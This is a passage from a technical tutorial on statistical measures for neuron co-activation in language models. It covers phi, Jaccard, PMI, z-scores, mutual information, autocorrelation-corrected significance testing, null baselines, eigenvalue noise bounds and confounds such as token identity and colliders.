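Two neurons can also have opposite effects, which no correlation between their activations will detect. In GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a last-layer neuron that makes the model's predictions less certain and a neuron one layer earlier that makes them more certain. The cosine between their output vectors is −0.886. This cosine depends only on the weights, not on whether the two neurons fire on the same tokens.

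### Phi and Jaccard for co-firing

For some questions, all that matters is whether each neuron fires. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the firing rates of two neurons and $p_{AB}$ the fraction of tokens on which both fire. Two common measures of co-firing are

$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB}-p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{p_{AB}}{p_A+p_B-p_{AB}}$$

Phi is the Pearson correlation between the two neurons' activations after replacing each activation with 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't. It is zero when the neurons fire independently. The Jaccard index is the number of tokens on which both neurons fire divided by the number on which at least one does.

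Phi and the Jaccard index both depend on the firing threshold. If two neurons have Gaussian pre-activations with a correlation of 0.5, phi is 0.33 with a threshold at the mean and about 0.12 with a threshold that each neuron exceeds on 1% of tokens. For gated neurons, the definition of firing must also specify which signs count. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares the features found by two kinds of sparse autoencoder, computes the Jaccard index under three definitions of firing, namely any non-zero value, only positive values and only negative values. The same definitions would work for gated neurons, with a small threshold in place of zero.

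The next table adds two more measures. The overlap coefficient is $p_{AB}$ divided by the smaller of the two firing rates. Simple matching is the fraction of tokens on which both neurons fire or neither does.

| Firing rates of the pair | Phi | Jaccard | Overlap | Simple matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% and 1%, the rarer always inside the commoner | 0.31 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.991 |
| 0.1% and 1%, unrelated | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.989 |
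| Both 1%, half of each neuron's firing shared | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| Both 50%, unrelated | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

In the top row, the rarer neuron never fires without the commoner one, but phi is only 0.31. When $p_A$ is the smaller rate, phi can't exceed

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}}$$

which is about 0.31 for these rates. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a specific neuron nested inside a general one, such as a neuron for chess openings that fires only where a neuron for games does. A cutoff of 0.5 would discard the pair. Dividing phi by its maximum gives 1 for the nested pair, but it also gives 1 to a neuron that has fired only once, if the other happened to fire on the same token. It's clearer to report two fractions: the commoner neuron fires on 100% of the rarer one's tokens, and the rarer one fires on 10% of the commoner one's.

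The Jaccard index does not correct for chance overlap, so two unrelated neurons that each fire on half of all tokens get the same score as two rare neurons that each fire on half of the tokens where the other fires. It is still useful for finding near-duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) treats features with an index above 0.5 as potentially redundant. If two features fire equally often, an index above 0.5 means that each fires on more than two thirds of the tokens where the other fires.

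A low Jaccard index is harder to interpret. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* calls a feature novel if its highest Jaccard index with any feature in a reference set is below 0.1, and reports that random firing sets of the same size often fall below that limit too. A feature could also count as novel if it fires only when a reference feature does, but less than a tenth as often, because their Jaccard index is then below 0.1.

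Simple matching is nearly useless for rare neurons, because almost all of the agreement comes from tokens on which neither fires.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found some evidence in favour of phi in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They grouped about 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B by how often they fired together, using in turn each of these four measures and the Dice score, a close relative of the Jaccard index. Phi produced the groups that best matched the directions of the features' vectors. This is a sensible test, but a measure could capture co-firing accurately and still match the geometry poorly.

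Li and colleagues also counted two features as firing together if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. This detects features that fire on the same topic but never on the same token. It works badly for neurons that fire often, since a neuron that fires on 1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, will fire at least once in 92% of blocks.

### Lift and pointwise mutual information

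Lift is the observed rate of co-firing divided by the rate expected if the neurons were independent, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) is its logarithm:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{p_{AB}}{p_A p_B}, \qquad \text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{p_{AB}}{p_A p_B}$$

Mohammad and Hirst trace PMI to Fano in 1961 in *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness*. In *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, Church and Hanks (1990) applied it to pairs of words. One use they suggested was helping a scanner distinguish "farm" from "form" when a smudged word appears between "federal" and "credit".

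The nested pair from the table has a lift of 100 and a PMI of 6.6, so lift reflects the association that phi understates. But lift can't exceed 1 divided by the larger firing rate, so two identical neurons that fire on half of all tokens have a lift of only 2.

Rare neurons have the opposite problem. Two neurons that each fire once in ten million tokens, on the same token, have a lift of ten million and a PMI of 23.3. The co-firing may well be a coincidence, but the pair will be at the top of any list sorted by PMI. A reference sheet titled *common statistics used in corpus linguistics* includes variants that square or cube the observed count before dividing by the expected one, which favours frequent pairs. With ten million tokens, squaring gives the pair that fires once the same score as two identical neurons that fire on 1% of tokens, and cubing gives the identical neurons a higher score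 (39.9 against 23.3). But the variants are no longer zero for independent neurons, so it's simpler to use ordinary PMI and require a minimum number of co-firings.

### The co-firing z-score

PMI also doesn't show how much evidence there is for an association. *Statistical significance for measures of collocation strength* (2020) lists the z-score among the few common measures that relate directly to significance, and uses computer simulation to get confidence limits for PMI. If $O$ is the observed number of co-firings among $n$ tokens and $E = n p_A p_B$ is the expected number, then

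$$z = \frac{O-E}{\sqrt{E(1-p_A p_B)}}$$

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used a z-score to find neurons that work together in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran ten million prompts and, at the last token of each, selected the five neurons in each layer with the largest attributions (estimates of how much each neuron influenced the prediction). They then counted how often each pair of neurons was selected together. Raw counts would have favoured neurons that often appear alongside many others, so they kept only pairs that were selected together at least 5 times and had a z-score of at least 8.

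The minimum count matters because z-scores are unreliable when $E$ is tiny. If two neurons are each selected on 100 of the ten million prompts, the expected number of joint selections is 0.001, and a single joint selection gives a z-score of about 32. For more typical neurons, the z-score is the stricter condition. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so the average neuron is selected on about 3,500 prompts. Two such neurons would be selected together about 1.2 times by chance, and need about ten joint selections to reach a z-score of 8.

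A high z-score doesn't mean a strong association. Compare two pairs on ten million prompts:

| Rate of each neuron | Expected together | Observed together | Lift | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50 | 5 | 12.6 |
| 20% | 400,000 | 405,000 | 1.01 | 8.1 |

Both pairs pass a threshold of 8, but the neurons in the second pair appear together only about 1% more often than expected by chance. "Always on" neurons, those selected on more than 20% of prompts, are the most likely to form pairs like the second. Shilov and colleagues separately identified 17 of these neurons and removed them from the final groups.

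The second pair's z-score also depends on the version of the formula. The corpus-linguistics sheet divides by $\sqrt E$, which gives 7.9, just below the threshold. Another version treats both firing rates as fixed and gives 9.9. In that version $z = \phi\sqrt n$, so for a fixed $\phi$ the score grows with the amount of text. At 100 million tokens, a $\phi$ of 0.0008 is enough for a z-score of 8. All of these versions assume that tokens are independent, so the scores are too high on ordinary running text.

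### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average of PMI over all combinations of the two neurons' values:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information is zero only if the neurons are independent, so it can detect relationships that correlations miss. For example, suppose a gated neuron has the value +1 on French (1% of tokens), −1 on JavaScript (another 1%) and 0 elsewhere, and another neuron has the value 1 on both and 0 elsewhere. The first neuron's value determines the second's. Their Pearson and rank correlations are both zero because the French and JavaScript tokens cancel, but their mutual information is 0.14 bits.

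Mutual information is also useful for measuring how a neuron's activation depends on token position, because the activation may not rise or fall steadily with position. Gurnee and colleagues used it to find position neurons in GPT-2, most of which were in the first three layers.

Mutual information is hard to compare across pairs because it can't exceed the entropy of either neuron. Two identical neurons that fire on 1% of tokens share only 0.08 bits. Two neurons that each fire on half of all tokens, and are both on or both off for two thirds of all tokens, also share about 0.08 bits. Dividing by the smaller of the two entropies gives 1 for the identical pair and 0.08 for the other.

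For continuous activations, the analyst has to sort the values into bins, which biases the estimate of mutual information upwards. With $K$ bins per neuron, unrelated neurons get an average estimate of about $(K-1)^2/(2n\ln 2)$ bits from $n$ tokens. For 20 bins and 10,000 tokens, that is 0.026 bits, a third of the mutual information between the identical rare neurons. With ten million tokens, the bias is negligible. Memory is the larger obstacle. Each pair needs 400 counts instead of one sum, so all the pairs within GPT2-medium would take about 7.7 TB. Analysts therefore have to limit the calculation to a shortlist of pairs, and a shortlist chosen by correlation will leave out pairs like the French and JavaScript one.

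### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do two neurons add to the stream in proportion to each other? | Pearson correlation of activations | A few shared outliers can produce it |
| Do they respond to similar inputs? | Pearson correlation of pre-activations | Says little about rare firing |
| Is the relationship increasing but curved? | Rank correlation | Misses shared rare firing unless resting values tie |
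| Do they fire on the same tokens more than chance predicts? | Phi | Low when firing rates differ |
| Are they near-duplicates? | Jaccard index | High by chance for common neurons |
| Does one fire only when the other does? | The two conditional fractions | Needs enough firings of the rarer neuron |
| How many times more often than chance do they fire together? | Lift or PMI | Needs a minimum count |
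| How strong is the evidence that they are associated at all? | Co-firing z-score | Read it together with lift |
| Is there any dependence, of whatever form? | Mutual information | No sign, and too costly for every pair |

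## Telling a real correlation from chance

In a finite text, two unrelated neurons almost never have a correlation of exactly zero. If tokens were independent samples, the correlation of an unrelated pair would vary around zero with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ tokens, or 0.0003 for ten million. The true standard error is usually larger, because nearby tokens tend to produce similar activations. Searching thousands of neurons for the best match also favours pairs whose errors happen to be large.

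### Why tokens are not independent samples

A neuron that responds to chess may be active throughout a chess article and inactive in the next hundred documents. A thousand tokens from that article give much less evidence than a thousand tokens from different documents would. The autocorrelation $\rho_a(k)$ measures this persistence as the correlation between a neuron's activation at one token and its activation $k$ tokens later.

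For two standardised neurons, the Pearson correlation is the average of the products $a_t b_t$. If the neurons are unrelated, the products at two tokens $k$ apart have a covariance of $\rho_a(k)\rho_b(k)$. Adding these up over all lags gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tokens that would give the same precision:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_a(k)\,\rho_b(k)}$$

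The sum includes lag 0, where both autocorrelations are 1. In *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) trace the correction to a 1935 paper by Bartlett, which covered only autocorrelations that shrink by a constant factor at each step.

The formula multiplies the two neurons' autocorrelations, so the estimated correlation loses precision only if both neurons are persistent. If one neuron follows the topic of the document and the other has no autocorrelation, every product except the one at lag 0 is zero, and the estimate loses no precision.

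Suppose ten million tokens come in documents of 1,024. For both neurons, activations at any two tokens of the same document correlate at 0.3, and different documents are unrelated. Each token then has 1,023 others in its document, so the sum is

$$1 + 1{,}023 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \approx 93.1, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{10{,}000{,}000}{93.1} \approx 107{,}000$$

Each document contributes about 11 independent tokens, so the standard error is 0.003, ten times what it would be if every token were independent. For long documents, the within-document correlation is roughly the variance of the neuron's document averages divided by its total variance, which makes it easy to estimate.

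Weak dependence between samples can increase the variance of a correlation more than strong dependence does, if the weak dependence lasts longer. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) gives the example of two series whose autocorrelation is 0.9 at the first step and is multiplied by 0.9 at each further step. The variance of their correlation is 9.53 times what it would be for independent samples, compared with 93 times for the documents above.

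Language models do have this kind of slow dependence. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured the average dot product between a layer's standardised activation vectors at two positions. In Gemma 2 9B, run on text from the Pile, this average fell more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Neurons in later layers may therefore have smaller effective sample sizes than those in early layers. But the dot product is an average over coordinates, weighted by variance, so a few persistent coordinates could account for much of it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the signals of individual sparse-autoencoder features also last longer in natural documents than in shuffled text. Analysts still have to measure the dependence for MLP neurons in their own data.

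The formula assumes that the true correlation is zero and that the autocorrelation is the same throughout the sequence. To check the second assumption, one can compare tokens with those 5 to 20 positions earlier, as *Priors in Time* (2025) does, and see whether the pattern changes along the sequence. Afyouni and colleagues developed a more general version that allows the true correlation to be nonzero. They tested it by correlating the signal from one region of a person's brain with 114 regions of a different person's brain, so any correlation should be due to chance. Treating the time points as independent made about 35% of the regions significant at the 5% level, and the correction reduced this to 2.6%.

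### Resampling whole documents

The document bootstrap gives an error bar without a formula for the autocorrelation. From a collection of 9,766 documents, the program draws 9,766 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then recomputes the correlation, and repeats both steps, say, 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval. Drawing single tokens instead would break up the documents and make the interval too narrow.

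The model has to run only once. For each document and pair of neurons, the program stores the token count, two means, two sums of squared deviations and one sum of cross-products. The merge rule given earlier then combines these numbers for each draw. At 8 bytes per number, this takes about 0.47 MB per pair, which is practical for a shortlist but not for billions of pairs.

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, applied the same idea to conversations between people and language models, resampling whole conversations instead of single turns. He tested whether measures of a turn were associated with labels for manipulative behaviour. Of 81 associations that were significant when he treated turns as independent, 47 remained significant under a bootstrap combined with a formula for the effective sample size. On held-out conversations, 57% of those 47 replicated, compared with 30%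 of those significant only in the uncorrected test.

The share he rejected, 42%, may be too high. His formula for the effective number of samples, $N(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, uses the autocorrelation of the measure but not of the label. It agrees with Bartlett's correction only if the label hardly changes within a conversation. When both series have $\rho = 0.8$, Bartlett's correction gives about twice as many effective samples.

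The bootstrap is unreliable if very few documents contain the relevant activity. If a correlation comes entirely from one document, about 37% of the draws leave that document out and give a correlation near zero. The resulting wide interval is a useful warning. But no resampling method can show how such documents vary if the text contains only one.

### The best of many chance correlations

The bootstrap also doesn't correct for having chosen a pair because its correlation was high. If a neuron is unrelated to all of $M$ candidates, its best correlation among them can still reach about

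$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{N_{\text{eff}}}}$$

For the 98,304 neurons of a second GPT2-medium and 107,000 effective tokens, the largest correlation expected by chance is $\sqrt{2 \times 11.5/107{,}000} \approx 0.015$. With only 1,000 documents of the same kind, it is about 0.046. An analyst who assumed ten million independent tokens would expect a limit of 0.0015 and could mistake chance correlations ten times that size for real ones.

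The limit grows very slowly with the number of candidates. Searching all 9.66 billion pairs between the two models raises it only from 0.015 to 0.021. The amount and variety of text matter much more.

The formula relies on chance correlations following a Gaussian distribution, which they don't for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose every neuron fires at the value 1 on ten random tokens out of ten million. The chance that a candidate fires on one of the same tokens as the neuron under study is $10 \times 10/10{,}000{,}000$, or one in 100,000, so on average about one of the 98,304 candidates will do so. The correlation for that pair is 0.1, far above the limit of 0.0015 for independent tokens. Requiring a minimum number of shared firings, preferably spread over several documents, prevents most of these false positives.

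### Correcting for many tests

At the 5% significance level, about 4,900 of 98,304 unrelated candidates would pass the test by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each candidate needs a p-value below $5 \times 10^{-7}$. With 107,000 effective tokens, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.015, close to the value given by the formula for the maximum.

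Bonferroni guards against even one false positive, which is stricter than most searches need. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the expected share of false positives among the results instead. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{M}$$

and accepts the first $k$ results. With $q = 0.05$, about 5% of the accepted pairs should be false on average. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence, but not for every kind. It also requires correct p-values. Schessl's original 81 associations had all passed this procedure, but their p-values came from tests that treated turns as independent.

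Choosing pairs on one half of the text and measuring their correlations on the other half removes the selection bias more directly. If a neuron is unrelated to all the candidates, its best match may reach a correlation of 0.02 on the first half by chance, but the same pair's correlation on the second half will average zero. If a pair is truly correlated, the second half gives an unbiased estimate of the correlation, apart from the usual slight bias of sample correlations.

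A correlation found in one half of a dataset can be checked on the other half. The data must be split by document rather than by token, and copies of the same web page or software licence should go in the same half. Even then, a misleading correlation can appear in both halves if its cause affects all text, such as outlier activations that neurons share at the first token of every sequence.

### What each null preserves

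The formulas depend on assumptions about autocorrelation and tails. We can avoid some of these assumptions by comparing the correlation with a null, which is the same correlation recomputed after altering the data or model to remove the effect of interest. Several nulls can be used, each suited to a different question.

| Null | What it preserves | What it removes | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
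| Shuffled tokens | Each neuron's distribution | Shared text and dependence between tokens | Could the distributions alone produce the correlation if tokens were independent? |
| Shuffled documents | Distribution, dependence within documents, position | Shared text | Does the correlation require both neurons to process the same document? |
| Circular shift | Distribution and order of activations | Shared text and usually shared position | Does the correlation require this exact alignment? |
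| Untrained network | Architecture, text, number of neurons | Everything learned | Did training produce the association? |
| Rotation baseline | Text, alignment, the layer's information | The neuron axes | Is the neuron a better match than a random mixture of neurons? |

Shuffling tokens means putting one neuron's column of activations in random order. Dravid and colleagues did this for all the neurons of one model at once when checking their matches between models. Shuffling is a good way to test whether the matching procedure creates matches from the shapes of the distributions, but it is too lenient as a test for a single pair. In the example with 107,000 effective tokens, shuffled correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.0003, while correlations between unrelated neurons have one of 0.003.

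Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, compared shuffling with other ways of building a null distribution, using brain recordings from 121 people listening to a story. They correlated features of the speech with reconstructions of those features from the recordings. Shuffling gave by far the narrowest spread of chance correlations. They preferred to pair each reconstruction with real speech from a different part of the story, which keeps the natural variation of both signals.

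For text, the equivalent is to shuffle documents. The program pairs neuron A's activations on one document with neuron B's on another, keeping the order within each. Position stays aligned, so two neurons that are both active only in the first half of every sequence will still correlate. The correlation that remains after shuffling shows how much of the original comes from position. Shuffling only among documents from the same source similarly shows how much comes from the kind of text. An analyst can then check whether two neurons that are both active on code have anything more specific in common.

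A circular shift moves one neuron's column along by some number of tokens and wraps the end around to the start. Short shifts are a problem because a topic neuron shifted by five tokens is still mostly aligned with the same topic. In Geirnaert and colleagues' five-second windows, this made the chance correlations average above zero. A column of ten million tokens is long enough to allow shifts longer than the longest document. If the text consists of 512-token sequences, shifting by multiples of 512 also keeps positions within the sequences aligned.

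*fastC-GC and fastC-GC** (2026) uses Fourier transforms to compute the correlations for all $L$ possible shifts together, in time proportional to $L\log L$. The p-value is the fraction of alignments, including the true one, whose correlation is at least as large in absolute value as the true one's. It can't be smaller than $1/L$, and it is valid only if shifting would not change the joint distribution of two unrelated columns. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, report a p-value of 1/12,045 from a circular-shift test of matched sparse-autoencoder features. This formula gives that value if none of 12,044 shifts produces an absolute correlation as large as the true alignment's. Such a p-value is convincing for one planned comparison, but reaching significance after a Bonferroni correction for 98,304 candidates would take about two million shifts.

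It takes less computation to include the selection of the best match in the null distribution. For each shuffle of the documents, the program records the neuron's largest correlation with any candidate, and the analyst compares the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. This accounts for the number of candidates, their correlations with one another, and heavy tails. A thousand shuffles are enough to test one neuron's best match at the 1% level.

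An untrained network can serve as a null baseline, with the same architecture and input text but random weights. Its correlations need not be due to chance, because a word has the same embedding each time it occurs, and two neurons can both respond to that word consistently, even in new text. Dravid and colleagues used this baseline to check whether the number of matches between models grew with model size even without training. It is less suitable for judging a particular pair of neurons, because untrained neurons may have very different activation distributions from trained ones.

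### The rotation baseline

The rotation baseline is the easiest of the five nulls to misread. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations $V$ of all the neurons in one layer by a square matrix $R$ of random Gaussian numbers, so each row of $RV$ is a random mixture of the layer's neurons. They then took a neuron in another model and compared its highest correlation with any of these mixtures to its highest correlation with a real neuron.

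Suppose the layer has 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and one of them is an exact copy of the neuron under study. The copy's correlation with that neuron is 1. In a typical random mixture of the layer's neurons, the copy has a weight of about $1/\sqrt{4{,}096} = 1/64$, and the best of 4,096 such mixtures has a correlation of about $\sqrt{2\ln 4{,}096}/64 \approx 0.06$. The copy's axis is therefore special, since it matches the neuron far better than random directions do.

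Suppose a neuron has a correlation of 0.3 with both the best real neuron in a layer and the best mixture of that layer's neurons. The excess correlation (the difference between the two) is zero, but with a standard error of 0.003, the correlation itself is about 100 standard errors from zero, so the association is real. The layer contains information related to the neuron, but that information is not concentrated on any one axis. The rotation baseline only tests whether the neuron axes are special, so an excess of zero does not mean that the correlation is due to chance.

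The mixtures differ from neurons in more than direction. They are usually closer to Gaussian, like other large sums, and neurons with a large variance dominate them. Standardising the neurons before mixing would remove the second difference.

### The eigenvalues of pure noise

An analyst can also test a layer's correlation matrix as a whole. Its eigenvectors are weighted combinations of the neurons, uncorrelated with one another, and each eigenvalue is the variance of one combination. If all the neurons were unrelated and the text were infinite, every eigenvalue would be 1. In a finite text, the many small chance correlations combine to make some eigenvalues larger and others smaller. For $p$ neurons and $n$ independent tokens, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the noise eigenvalues between

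$$\lambda_\pm = \left(1 \pm \sqrt{p/n}\right)^2$$

With 3,072 neurons (one layer of GPT-2 small) and 30,720 effective tokens, $p/n = 0.1$, and the correlation matrix's eigenvalues would range from about 0.47 to 1.73 by chance. An eigenvalue well above 1.73 suggests that a group of neurons varies together.

Eigenvalues can also miss real correlations. According to *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026), an eigenvalue separates from the noise only if its true value exceeds $1+\sqrt{p/n}$, about 1.32 here. A group of $m$ neurons that all correlate at $r$ has a true eigenvalue of $1+(m-1)r$. For 100 neurons correlating at 0.005, this is about 1.5, so the group is detectable even though each correlation is smaller than its standard error of 0.0057. For ten neurons correlating at 0.03, it is only 1.27, which is too low to detect, but tests of single pairs can find the group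 because each correlation is more than five standard errors from zero. Testing single pairs therefore works better than eigenvalues for small groups with stronger correlations, but worse for large groups with weak ones.

Dependence between tokens widens the noise range. At the earlier rate of 93 tokens per effective token, 30,720 effective tokens come from about 2.86 million actual ones. Using the raw count would put the upper edge at 1.07, and everything between there and 1.73 would look like structure. Even the effective sample size gives only a rough edge. In the example, 30% of each neuron's variance lies between documents, and there are only about 2,792 documents to sample it from. The upper edge is then approximately

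$$0.7 + 0.3\left(1+\sqrt{3{,}072/2{,}792}\right)^2 \approx 1.96$$

Heavy-tailed activations can also push eigenvalues past the formula's edge. With 3,072 neurons and 30,720 tokens, if every neuron has an activation ten standard deviations from its mean at the same token, that token alone adds $3{,}072 \times 10^2/30{,}720 = 10$ to an eigenvalue. Two neurons that each fire only once, on the same token, have a correlation of 1 and produce an eigenvalue of 2. Shuffling the documents separately for each neuron and recomputing the eigenvalues gives a more realistic edge than the formula, though shared position effects will remain.

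The spectrum of real activations is very different from the noise range. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, over about 10,000 sequences from the Pile, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix approximately follow a power law in their rank. Differences in variance between residual dimensions may explain some of this, and a correlation matrix would remove them. The covariance matrix of the tokens in the text also has a power-law spectrum, so the activations may partly reflect the statistics of language.

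When a spectrum follows a power law, a large eigenvalue does not necessarily indicate a separate group of neurons. In *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features*, Fleig (2026) simulated 400 observed features as random mixtures of 300 hidden ones, with the variance of the $m$-th hidden feature proportional to $m^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1.1$, the largest eigenvalues stood apart from the rest even though the data had no other structure. Fleig proposes this model as a null for power-law data. A spectrum that departs from the model's predictions by more than the expected fluctuation would be evidence of further structure, whereas almost any real layer would depart from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

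### Significance and size

A large correlation can be weak evidence if the effective sample is small. When Geirnaert and colleagues filtered the loudness of speech to a narrow band around one cycle per second, the filtered signal gave some of the highest correlations in their study, although it carries almost no information about what the speaker said. A five-second window contains only about five cycles of such a signal, so two unrelated signals can easily correlate by chance.

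With millions of tokens, the opposite mistake is more common, which is to treat a negligible correlation as important because it is statistically significant. At 107,000 effective tokens, a correlation of 0.006 is significant at the 5% level for a pair chosen in advance, but a linear fit to one neuron would explain less than 0.004% of the other's variance. With ten times as much text, a correlation of 0.002 is significant. Neurons in the same model process the same text and often take their input from the same residual stream, so few pairs are likely to have a true correlation of exactly zero. Enough text will therefore make nearly all correlations significant, as it does with tests of a distribution's shape.

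It's more useful to choose the smallest correlation of interest, for example 0.1, before looking at the results, and then keep only the pairs whose whole confidence interval lies above it. When two neurons correlate at 0.5 across thousands of documents, sampling error is usually small, and changing the corpus will probably alter the correlation much more.

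## What makes two neurons correlate

A correlation too large to be chance could have several causes. Both neurons may detect the same feature, or different features that tend to occur on the same tokens. One neuron may supply part of the other's input. Both may also have a small weight on a direction of the residual stream that varies far more than the rest. To distinguish these causes, an analyst can split the correlation by token, compare the two neurons' weights, or change one neuron's activation and see whether the other's changes.

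### Where real correlations come from

The simplest case is two neurons that fire on the same word. Gurnee and colleagues found many of these in GPT2-medium, mostly in the first two layers.

Neurons that detect different features can also correlate. Many of the neurons in the same study fire on any non-English text. One of these would correlate with a neuron for German articles, because neither fires on English. A shared response to token position can also make neurons correlate. Sometimes two neurons respond to the same feature one token apart. For example, one GPT-2 neuron fires when the previous token contains a comma. It would rarely fire on the same token as a neuron for commas, and their correlation would only appear after shifting one neuron's activations by one token.

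If neuron A is in an earlier layer than neuron B, A may feed B through the residual stream. At a given token, A's direct contribution to B's pre-activation is

$$\frac{a_A\,(w_{\text{out}}^A\cdot w_{\text{in}}^B)}{s}$$

where $s$ is the number by which the normalisation step divides the stream. If A's activation is 4, the dot product is 0.5 and $s$ is 2, A raises B's pre-activation by 1. Neurons in the same layer all take their input from the stream before any of them adds to it. On a fixed text, they can't affect one another, so any correlation between them comes from their inputs.

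A dominant direction in the residual stream can make neurons correlate even if their input weights are orthogonal. Suppose the stream has variance 101 along one direction and 1 along every other, and two neurons have orthogonal input vectors of length 1, each with a cosine of 0.1 with the dominant direction. The extra variance along that direction adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the covariance of their pre-activations and to each variance. The covariance is then 1 and each variance is 2, so the correlation is $1/2$. Removing the dominant direction from the stream changes the correlation to about −0.01.

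### Splitting a correlation by token

The law of total covariance separates the part of a correlation that comes from token identity from the rest. If $g$ is the identity of the token, then

$$\mathrm{cov}(a,b) = \mathrm{cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[a\mid g],\,\mathbb{E}[b\mid g]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(a,b\mid g)\big]$$

The first term is the covariance between the neurons' average activations for each token, such as "the" or "Paris". The second is the average covariance among different occurrences of the same token. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

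$$r = \sqrt{R_aR_b}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-R_a)(1-R_b)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

where $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the fractions of each neuron's variance that token identity explains.

Suppose token identity explains half of each neuron's variance, the token averages correlate at 0.8, and the remainders correlate at 0.1. The total correlation is then

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

Token identity accounts for 0.40 of the two neurons' total correlation of 0.45. An analyst who saw only the total might look for a shared topic or grammatical role, when the neurons mostly respond to the same tokens. The contribution from token identity can also be cancelled by the contribution from everything else. If the parts of the activations that token identity doesn't explain correlated at −0.8 instead, the total would be zero, and a search for correlated pairs would miss two strong relationships.

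The calculation needs each neuron's average activation on every token. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and all 98,304 neurons of GPT2-medium, the averages take about 20 GB at 4 bytes each, but for a shortlist of neurons they take very little. Groups with few members bias the result. If a token occurs only once, a neuron's average for it is just the activation on that occurrence, so the calculation attributes that activation entirely to token identity. With 50,000 distinct tokens in a text of ten million, this shifts only about 0.5% of the within-token covariance into the between-token term. Grouping by pairs of adjacent tokens produces many more small groups and a larger bias.

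### Partial correlation and matched subsets

Partial correlation removes the influence of a third variable $c$, such as a score for how much a document is about finance:

$$r_{ab\cdot c} = \frac{r_{ab}-r_{ac}\,r_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{bc}^2)}}$$

If both neurons correlate at 0.7 with the finance score, the score alone would make them correlate at 0.49. An observed correlation of 0.49 therefore gives a partial correlation of zero, and an observed 0.6 gives about 0.22. With several control variables, the analyst regresses each neuron's activation on all of them and correlates the residuals.

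Partial correlation removes only linear effects, and it works badly if the control variable is measured poorly. Suppose topic explains the whole correlation of 0.49, but the analyst's topic score correlates at only 0.8 with the true topic. Each neuron then correlates at 0.56 with the score, and the partial correlation is 0.26 instead of zero. The analyst could easily mistake this remainder for a direct connection between the neurons.

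It usually isn't possible to correlate two neurons' pre-activations while controlling for all the other neurons in the layer. GPT2-medium, for example, computes 4,096 pre-activations per layer from a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, so the other neurons normally determine each pre-activation exactly, leaving no variation to correlate.

Comparing neurons on tokens matched for identity, position and source avoids the assumption of linearity. For example, one could measure the correlation only on the word "the", at positions 100 to 200, in Wikipedia articles. If the two neurons still correlate, differences in the current token or the source can't explain it, and differences in position can explain very little. A correlation near zero is harder to interpret, because the neurons may not vary much on such a narrow set of tokens.

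### Controlling for the wrong variable

Controlling for a third neuron can create a correlation between two unrelated neurons. Suppose neurons A and B are unrelated, and a later neuron C has a pre-activation equal to A plus B plus noise, where A, B and the noise have equal variance. A and B each correlate with C at 0.58. Their correlation with each other is zero, but their partial correlation given C is −0.5, because among tokens where C has the same value, a high A has to come with a low B or low noise. Statisticians call a variable like C, which two others both influence, a collider.

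Selecting tokens can have the same effect. Two independent on-off neurons that each fire on 1% of tokens have zero correlation over the whole text. Among tokens where at least one fires, their correlation is about −0.99, because nearly every such token activates exactly one of them. Pooling the top examples of both neurons before computing the correlation may introduce this bias. Keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly can also distort the correlation, since both neurons may influence the answer.

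It's safer to control for properties of the input text, such as the current token, its position and the source of the document. If A affects B only through a third neuron, controlling for that neuron hides a real connection.

### Comparing the two neurons' weights

Comparing two neurons' weights gives evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of text. For ungated neurons, the main comparisons are the cosine between their input vectors and the cosine between their output vectors.

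| Input vectors | Output vectors | Likely relationship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar | Similar | Near-duplicates |
| Similar | Opposite | Same detector, contributions that cancel |
| Similar | Unrelated | Same detector, different effects |
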